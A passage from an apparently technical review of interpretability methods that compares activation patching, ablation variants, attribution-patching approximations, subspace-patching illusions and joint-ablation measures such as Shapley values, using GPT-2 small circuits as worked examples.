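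### Two findings about the same eight heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched each backup head before and after patching all three name movers, to test whether the backup head matters more once the name movers are gone. A positive effect means that patching the head lowers the score.

| Backup | Behaviour | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers patched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
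| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to John's second mention | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
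| L11H2 | Attends to John's first mention | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Removing the name movers hardly affects three of the four heads that look most like them. This seems to contradict Gong and colleagues, who found that the backup heads as a group become far more important.

Grouping explains most of the apparent conflict. The changes in the last column add up to 1.06, which is similar in size to the interaction of 0.72 that Gong and colleagues measured between the two groups. The two figures needn't match exactly, since the backups may interact with one another. Both teams therefore found a strong interaction overall. In the single-head figures it is spread very unevenly, with L11H2 and L10H2 accounting for about four-fifths of the total and the four name-mover-like heads for only a tenth. The teams also agree about L10H6, which Gong and colleagues use as their example of a silent backup.

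Compensation can also depend on how many name movers a researcher removes. L10H10's effect grows by 0.05 when L9H9 is the only name mover patched, but doesn't grow when all three are patched.

The type of ablation is a less convincing explanation, although it could change the sizes of the effects. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. A zeroed name mover writes nothing, but a patched one may write a wrong name, and later heads could respond differently to that. Removing the three name movers lowered the score by 5 per cent when Wang and colleagues used averages, and by 11 per cent when Gong and colleagues used zeros. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with averages, random samples and artificial noise, and the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. But they took those values from ordinary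 task sentences, not from sentences with unrelated names, so they didn't test the exact difference between the two studies.

Normalisation doesn't seem to be responsible either. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

The choice of outcome may matter more than either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the difference between two names' logits, whereas Gong and colleagues' growth ranking uses the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backup heads, less than 1 per cent of the effect on the broader measure lies along the difference between the two names. A head could therefore rise a long way in the ranking while its effect on the logit difference barely changed.

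Wang and colleagues first chose the eight backups by a different measure, the direct effect. Removing the name movers increases the backups' direct contributions by 1.11 in total, but it increases the effects of ablating them one at a time by only about 0.45, presumably because other heads partly compensate for each further loss. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 may therefore be backups by direct effect but not by the measure Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. Checking this would mean scoring all eight heads on each measure under both kinds of ablation, which is a small job, since Gong and colleagues' full scan of GPT-2 small takes about six seconds.

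## Whether the kind and size of the change distort the result

A measured effect is specific to the change that produced it. The result can be misleading about what a component normally does if the researcher estimates the effect of a change from a much smaller one, chooses an unusual replacement value, or puts the network into a state that no text would produce.

### Estimating a large change from a small one

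Patching one component takes one run of the model, and large models have a great many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with an estimate. The researcher runs the model once on the clean input and once on the corrupted one. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, then gives the slope of the score with respect to every component's output. For each component,

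estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) × slope at the clean output.

This is a *first-order approximation*, which treats the response as a straight line. It therefore risks the error described at the start: extrapolating from a small change to a large one.

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the difference between the tokens' attention scores. In the clean run z is 8, so the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.00034. If a change sets z to 0, multiplying the slope by the change in z predicts a fall of 8 × 0.00034, or about 0.003, but the weight actually falls to 0.5. The curve is nearly flat at z = 8 because the weight can hardly rise any further, and it gets much steeper as z approaches 0. For the reverse change, from z = 0 to z = 8, the starting slope is 0.25, so the estimate is a rise of 2, four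 times the true one.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B. Many of the components whose effects attribution patching badly underestimated were queries and keys, the lists of numbers a head uses to compute its attention weights. They remedy this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the slope only for the later steps. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

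Kramár and colleagues also found errors where a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, it puts the total at 0.01. To reduce such errors, they repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution to the slope, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer responsible for the negative part exposes the positive part. Of the three neurons this helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

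Underestimates matter more than overestimates here, because researchers usually go on to patch the highest-scoring components directly. That check exposes any components that scored too high, but misses those that scored too low to be selected.

### Averaging the slope along the way

A more general remedy is to measure the slope at several points between the two values and average the results, a method known as *integrated gradients*. In the attention example, the slopes at z = 7, 5, 3 and 1 are 0.0009, 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Their average, 0.0623, gives an estimated fall of 0.4987, compared with a true fall of 0.4997. This requires several backward passes for each component instead of one for all of them.

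Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose accounting for curvature as well as slope by adding half the second derivative times the square of the change. At z = 8 this raises the estimate only from 0.003 to 0.013, because the curve there is almost straight as well as almost flat. Splitting the change into four equal steps and applying the correction at each one raises the estimate to 0.45.

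The table compares the methods with exact patching. It gives each method's average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Slope averaged over 10 points | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 17.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
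| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | not run | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | not run | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Both remedies work well on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, but the single-step correction makes the estimate much worse in Pythia-410M, where the change is too large for it. The factual recall results are harder to explain because both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet in Gemma-2-2B their errors level off at nearly the same large value. Something other than step size may cause part of that error.

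Zhang and Wang didn't average slopes in the largest models because they estimated that it would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. But by their own count, the five-step correction needs just as many backward passes per head, so it isn't obvious that the correction takes less computation.

Such errors can move a head far down a ranking. L4H11 in GPT-2 small helps to detect repeated names, and exact patching ranks it 7th. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would leave it out. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

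Zhang and Wang also divide the curvature term by the first-order estimate to get a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the warnings were false alarms. That is acceptable if a warning only prompts a second, more careful calculation. They describe a similar approach in current practice, where researchers estimate effects broadly and patch directly only for a shortlist. Zhang and others have since proposed using a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

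### What to put in the component's place

An exact ablation still requires a replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 or 11, each on a third of prompts, and the model's loss (its error on the task) rises by the square of the difference between the replacement and the true output.

| Replacement | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100.67 |
| The mean, 10 | 0.67 |
| The output on a randomly chosen prompt | 1.33 |
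| The best constant | 0.67 |

Nearly all the damage from zero ablation comes from removing the 10 that is present on every prompt. That constant carries no information about the prompt, though a later layer may depend on it. Zero ablation therefore makes the component look about 150 times as important as mean ablation does. Neither figure is a mistake, because only zero ablation includes the effect of removing the constant.

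Replacing a component's output with its mean isn't always a mild change, because the component may never produce that value. If it outputs −5 on half of all prompts and 5 on the rest, its mean is zero. Resampling instead uses the component's output on another prompt, so the value is one the component does produce. That value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the run, and it can introduce false information, such as a wrong name.

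*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, found by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better on average, because a random draw from several values can't beat the best of them. This method clearly measures how well the model can perform without information from the component. It is less suited to measuring what the component contributes in normal use, since the search might find a constant that happens to make later layers compensate.

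The choice of ablation method also affects the size of a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation to preserve performance. This is probably because zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their usual range, which makes the irrelevant component look necessary.

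The choice of replacement values affects some rankings much more than others. On the indirect object task, changing the source of the patched values moved head L5H5 from second place to outside the top 26, but Gong and colleagues' ranking of backups hardly depended on the replacement.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Networks often spread one piece of information across many neurons, so researchers also patch *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They measure how far each run's activity extends along the direction, then change only that amount. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

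Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, whose values are

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x),

and whose output is 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3. The output always equals x. Unit h3 carries the input to the output. Unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h2 is connected but *dormant*, since it is zero for every input.

Now take a run with x = 1, where the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and patch into it from a run with x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patch along the direction that points equally towards h1 and h2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The second run extends 5/√2 along this direction and the first only 1/√2. To close the difference of 4/√2, the patch adds

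(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0),

and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch left h3 unchanged. It took a difference in h1, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote half of it into h2, which does. Patching h3 would also have given 5, so someone who looked only at the output might wrongly conclude that the chosen direction carries x. Replacing h1 and h2 completely would have given (5, 0, 1) and left the output at 1, so the partial change has an effect that a full replacement of the same two units doesn't.

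Something similar can easily happen in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and converts their activity into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the indirect object task. The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) explains that this method trains one or more perpendicular directions so that patching along them changes the model's behaviour as a hypothesis predicts.

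The table below shows how much each patch lowered the score and how often it switched the model's answer to the other name. The "null part" of a direction is the part that the next matrix maps to zero.

| What they patched | Fall in score | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
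| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly raised the score, but patching one direction within it cut the score by nearly half. Removing the direction's null part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of that drop. The direction in the residual stream, where Wang and colleagues' circuit suggests the information should be, kept most of its effect in the same test. This is good evidence that the MLP patch created a signal instead of finding one that was already there.

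### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions and regard them as facts about how networks distribute information. Natural activity usually varies along directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so even a direction that the network uses can have a component that the matrix maps to zero.

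They show this with h3 in the toy network. Relative to the output weights (0, 2, 1), the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8, rather than to 5, so by that test even the obviously correct direction counts as an illusion.

The 1.8 figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. But the dormant direction then passes the test too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that isn't null. The toy network is too small for this test to distinguish good directions from bad ones. The comparison in GPT-2 small doesn't have that problem, since hundreds of directions affect the layer's output.

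Wu and colleagues also object to the measure because the score can fall by about half without the answer changing. This happens, for example, when a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 and raises the other name's by the same amount. They interpret the 4.2 per cent of switched answers as a failure to find anything. The objection is weaker for GPT-2 small because its usual score is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

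The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, training could probably find an answer-switching direction in many parts of the model, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

The two groups agree more about GPT-2 than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect object task, patching the residual stream after layer 8 switched the answer as predicted in about 70 per cent of cases, while patching the MLP did so in 4 per cent. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The groups still disagree about how to describe a patch that works by a route the model doesn't normally use. The route may not matter to a researcher who wants to steer the model, but it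 clearly matters to one who wants to know how the model produces its usual answers.

### States that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions commonly produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that patching individual neurons will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neuron axes. They also tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search, on trained models, and the altered states differed from natural ones in every case.

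A change that pushes activations outside their natural region is harmless if it lies entirely in a null direction, because it then has no effect on later parts of the network. But it can distort the result if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

In their example, a layer receives four numbers (a, b, c, d) and has three units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

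- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. A researcher subtracts the class B average from the class A average, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to a class B input to see whether the answer changes.

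Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 rises to 0.5, and the answer becomes "A". Because unit 3 is inactive on all four natural inputs, this result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A, even though it seems to confirm that the researcher has found the difference between the classes.

Grant and colleagues then extend the network so that a separate context signal can trigger a third answer, "C". An ordinary class B input needs a signal above 1.25 to produce "C", but after the patch, 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weak signals would see the expected "A" every time and miss this side effect.

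As a partial remedy, they train the direction with a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. In artificial tasks, directions trained this way also transferred better to new classes. They caution that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, partly because the answer depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For example, unit 3 would not be a problem if the researcher claimed only that adding the vector changes the answer.

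### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions even without hidden pathways, backups or interactions. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised network whose score is a sum of contributions. The network outputs one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

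Suppose three components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the rest of the network always contributes 0.5. The score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching any one component's output from A into the run on B raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and switches the answer. Zeroing any one component on B raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the answer stays the same. Zeroing all three raises the score to 0.5 and switches the answer.

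If a component contributes p on input A and q on input B, patching from A changes the score on B by p − q, while zeroing changes it by −q. Patching therefore measures the difference between the component's contributions on two inputs, while zero ablation measures its contribution on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small. The component that outputs about 10 on every prompt is the opposite case, because patching it barely changes the score and zeroing it changes the score a lot.

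The two interventions in this example disagree because they change the score by different amounts, 1.5 and 0.5, and only the larger change crosses the threshold. Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but the score is a plain sum and every component has the same effect in every setting. Someone who recorded the score as well as the answer would see no conflict.

To look for the same pattern in trained networks, Khemais trained small transformers on a lookup task. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the final token was the key to look up or a coded version of it. In one network, patching the first MLP layer's output switched the answer in 85 per cent of cases. When Khemais edited that layer's weights to delete the directions that distinguished the two formats, 57 per cent of answers were still correct. In almost all the other cases, the network looked up the coded key without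 decoding it. This fits the theorem, but with 43 per cent of answers wrong, the result doesn't show that the layer is dispensable, and interactions could also have contributed.

A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), studies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model. For each of five pairs of names in the indirect object task, Khemais used a search to pick six heads or MLP layers that best switched the model from one name to the other when patched together. Khemais then zeroed the same six together.

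| Names | Share of the score gap restored by patching | Difference between the patching and zeroing effects | Share of the gap left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Sarah, Tom | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The two interventions disagreed for every pair of names. Both changed all six components at once, so the result doesn't test the claim that one component can be sufficient while no single ablation matters. A direct test would patch and zero each component of a circuit separately. The theorem also doesn't predict the size of the differences, so the table shows that the two measurements differ in a real model, but not why.

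The Anna and Mike circuit is the most extreme case. Patching its six components reproduced the whole difference between the two sentences, but zeroing them left three-quarters of it. Other components must therefore be able to distinguish the sentences when these six are zeroed, but Khemais did not establish whether they also do so in the intact model.

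## Whether joint tests of components are affordable and informative

Khemais changed six components at once, but tested only one group of six for each pair of names. The attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form about 11 billion groups of six. Nobody can test them all, so researchers running joint tests have to decide which groups to change and how to summarise the results.

### How fast the cost grows

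The table shows the number of possible joint ablations of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The times assume 50 ablations a second, roughly the speed at which Gong and colleagues scanned the same model.

| Heads ablated together | Number of groups | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.4 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 4 days |
| Any number | 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43 | 10^34 years |

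In a model this small, researchers can test every pair of heads, and even every triple. Testing every pair would expose any two heads that can fully replace each other, as well as any set of three heads where any two are enough. It wouldn't expose a head that matters only once all three name movers are gone. To find such a head without knowing where to look, a researcher would have to ablate four heads at a time. Joint tests are much harder in larger models. The 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs and 287 million triples, and each run takes longer.

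In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied sentences like "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", where changing the last word to "available" changes whom "he" refers to. They swapped internal values between the two versions, one head at a time, and found significant effects for 23 of the 64 heads in the language model ALBERT. They warned that testing heads one at a time over-counts jointly necessary heads and misses redundant ones. They would have preferred to search all combinations of heads for the smallest sets that are both necessary and sufficient, but considered this intractable.

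### Ways to test fewer groups

Grouping heads that seem to do the same job and testing each group as a unit reduces the number of tests the most. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes, which have only 128 combinations. But this relies on the classes being right, and it can't reveal interactions within a class. Heads with opposite effects can also cancel out when patched together. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, patching the backup head L9H7 lowers the score about as much as patching L11H2 raises it, so someone who patched only those two together might see no effect. Conditional co-ablation also needs few tests, two per remaining head, but it finds only heads that interact with the group removed first.

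ACDC, a greedy search program that needs no classes, starts with the whole network and goes through the connections between components one by one. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from a corrupted input, and permanently deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied ACDC to five models of the Pythia family, two of which have 80,581 connections each. One pass through either of those two takes about 80,581 tests, while testing every subset of connections would take 2^80,581. Even so, their extractions took about 736 hours of GPU time, which limited how often they could repeat them.

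If two heads are redundant, a greedy search deletes the first one it tests, because removing it doesn't change the behaviour. It then keeps the other, because the behaviour now depends on it. The resulting circuit works, but which head it contains depends on the order of testing. A search that starts with nothing and adds one component at a time has trouble with joint necessity. Like the keys to the two-key safe, neither component helps alone, so the search never adds the first one.

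Small losses also accumulate. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured changes in the output using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In Pythia-70m, the threshold for a single deletion was about 0.0016, but the finished circuit differed from the full model by 0.24.

Other programs assign every connection a number from 0 (ablated) to 1 (intact). They adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent, with a penalty for each connection left on. Such a program can find two jointly necessary components if both numbers start between 0 and 1, because raising either one then helps. But when two heads are redundant, the best solution keeps only one, because keeping both would increase the penalty. Any search for the smallest sufficient set, whether greedy or learned, leaves out spare components by design.

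Random sampling doesn't commit the researcher to one set. If each head has an even chance of being off, though, a typical sample removes 72 of the 144, and the model may no longer do the task at all. Ablating each head with a probability of 5 per cent keeps the model closer to normal, but then a given pair is off together in only one sample in 400, and a given group of four in one in 160,000. Sampling is good for estimating averages and poor for finding rare combinations. (A fractional design chooses the subsets systematically, but mixes some interactions with other effects.)

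### What a Shapley value leaves out

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a joint result among the components that produced it. Imagine switching components on one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one adds when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. If there are n components and v(S) is the outcome when only those in the set S are on, the value of component j is

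φj = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of components in S and the sum runs over every set S of the other components. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before j.

Two components have only two orders.

| Order | OR: A adds | OR: B adds | AND: A adds | AND: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
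| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Redundancy and joint necessity get the same result, as they did with the simple averages for the pumps and the keys. With three components, each gets one third whether the effect requires all three, any two, or any one of them, because the shares must be equal and add up to the full joint effect of 1.

In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) object that a component can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are on. They propose using its smallest contribution in any setting instead of the average. When either of two components is enough (OR), the smallest contribution is 0, which correctly marks each as dispensable. But it is also 0 when both are needed (AND), because the first one switched on adds nothing by itself. Their method therefore assumes that a component that adds nothing in one setting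 still adds nothing when more components are on, which is false for AND. They expect the assumption to suit circuits made of fairly independent parts, but caution that it could fail under strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or reorganisation after an ablation, which are the cases that make joint tests worth running.

Estimating Shapley values takes a manageable amount of compute. One random order of GPT-2 small's heads takes 144 runs, so 1,000 orders would take about 48 minutes at the speed assumed above. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a formula that needs less compute. It adds half of each of a head's pairwise interactions to the head's own term and ignores larger groups. For the three heads where any two are enough, the single terms are 0 and the pairwise terms are 1, so the formula would give each head a score of 1, three times its Shapley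 value of one third. The paper also calculates its terms from how varied the heads' attention patterns are, without any intervention, so its scores don't measure causal effects.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (June 2026) proposed reporting three numbers for each component. They measure the component's gain, which is how much switching it on reduces the model's loss, in every setting of the other components. The *unique* part U is the smallest gain. The *redundant* part R is the gain with all the others off, minus U. The *synergistic* part S is the largest gain minus the gain with all the others off. The three parts add up to the largest gain.

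| Rule | Gain with the other off | Gain with the other on | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

This separates the two cases that the Shapley value does not distinguish. Aghilar and colleagues also prove that scores for pairs can be wrong when three inputs act together. Their example has the same rule as the lamp with three switches, each equally likely to be on or off. A predictor applies the rule, but receives a random value in place of any switch position the researcher withholds. Its average squared error is 0 when it receives all three positions and ½ when any are withheld, because its prediction is then right only half the time. Adding a switch's position therefore lowers the error only when the other two are already available, and then by ½, so U and R are 0 and S is ½.

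Some common scores for pairs count only the interaction that belongs to the pair itself, which is zero here. Others average the pair's interaction over two cases, one with the third switch's position missing and one with it present. In the predictor's output, the interaction is 0 when that position is missing. When the position is present, the interaction is +½ if the lamp is on and −½ if the lamp is off. The average is therefore +¼ or −¼, which looks like a weak interaction between two switches and does not show that all three matter.

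The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues note that it covers this rule and does not prove that such scores fail everywhere. The three-way term of the full expansion would also reveal the effect, so the error comes from stopping at pairwise terms.

The three-part profile also fails to distinguish some components that behave differently. A key to a two-key safe, a key to a three-key safe, and each of three heads where any two are enough all have U and R at 0 and S at 1. Such a head adds nothing alone, 1 when one other head is on, and nothing when both others are on. Its redundant part is therefore 0, although a researcher can remove it from the intact model without any loss. Aghilar and colleagues' separate scores for pairs do detect this redundancy. They measure the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy between two components in any setting,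 and both are 1 for these heads.

### All combinations of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues tried this on ten heads in GPT-2 small involved in the indirect object task. They ran all 1,024 combinations on five sets of 30 prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average on sentences with unrelated names. The table gives the effects on the usual score for seven of the ten heads.

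| Head | Role | Gain with the other nine off | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

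Restoring L9H9 while the other nine heads are off does almost nothing, probably because the S-inhibition heads are among the nine and a name mover needs their signal to favour Mary over John. In its best setting, L9H9 adds 0.53 to the score. How much patching one head at a time reveals about L9H9 depends on the starting point. Aghilar and colleagues describe the head as nearly invisible to this method, but it had the largest effect in the model when Vaidyanathan and colleagues denoised single heads. L9H6 lowers the score by 1.2 in its worst setting, which fits their finding that patching it in an otherwise intact model improves the answer.

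The pair scores mostly make sense. L5H5 and the four S-inhibition heads, which use its signal, had an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. L5H5 and L3H0, which both help to detect the repeated name, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. However, Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but the three name movers had more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), and synergy was even more dominant among the S-inhibition heads.

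They also extended the analysis to 26 heads. Running all 67 million combinations would take about two and a half years at the same speed, so these results presumably come from a sample. The profiles changed a great deal. L9H9's synergy rose from 0.59 to 2.56, and L8H6's unique part fell from 0.32 to 0.02. A head's profile therefore depends on which heads the researcher chose to vary. The larger set also differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' circuit, because it omits three of the eight backups.

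Testing only a sample of settings biases the estimates of all three parts. If the sample misses the setting where a head contributes least, the estimate of U is too high, which makes the estimate of R too low because R is measured from U. If it misses the setting where the head contributes most, the estimate of S is too low. Measurement noise has the opposite effect, since the largest of many noisy values tends to be an overestimate. Without noise, a negative U in a sample shows that the head makes the answer worse in some setting, but a positive U doesn't show that the head helps in every setting.

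### Testing a whole explanation

A researcher can also propose an explanation of how the network does the task and test it as a whole. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. It is *faithful* if it does the task about as well alone as the whole model does. It is *complete* if the two still match after the researcher removes any part of the circuit from both. It is *minimal* if every component affects the circuit's performance, even if only after some other part has been removed.

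If heads A and B are redundant, a circuit that contains only A is faithful but incomplete. When a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model still works because it has B. A circuit with both heads is complete, and it is also minimal, because removing A matters once B is gone. These definitions handle redundancy well, but checking completeness in full means testing every subset of heads that could be removed, and a 26-head circuit has 67 million of them.

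Other teams use the same words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues define minimality as the share of the network's connections that the circuit keeps, and they test necessity by removing the whole circuit and running what is left. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of their 75 circuits, which shows that each of those 69 was necessary as a whole, but not that every connection in it was.

The result also depends on what the researcher leaves active outside the circuit. Many studies restore every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this in Pythia-1.4b, the accuracy of one set of connections was 85 percentage points higher than when they restored only that set.

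*Causal scrubbing* tests claims about what information each component carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only where John first appears in the sentence. The researcher replaces their outputs with outputs from other sentences in which the repeated name first appears in the same place. In the same run, every component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant gets its output from an unrelated sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the average score should stay about the same. This hypothesis would probably fail, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also pass on which name is repeated. Replacing all the supposedly irrelevant components together keeps a redundant one from making up for the loss of another that the hypothesis wrongly left out. But a hypothesis can pass because it rules out very little. If it implies that every detail of the sentence matters,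 the only permitted replacement is the original sentence, so the score can't change.

### A small interchange test

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats causal scrubbing, ablation and patching as special cases of one theory. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which applies activation patching to the network and the algorithm in parallel.

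Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a. Both algorithms always give the right answer, so a researcher can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses. The researcher suspects that component h holds a + b, so she runs the network on (4, 5, 9) and saves the value of h, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with h replaced by the saved value.

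- If h holds a + b, the saved value is 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.
- If h holds b + c, the saved value is 14 and the output is 1 + 14 = 15.
- If h plays no part, the output is still 6.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

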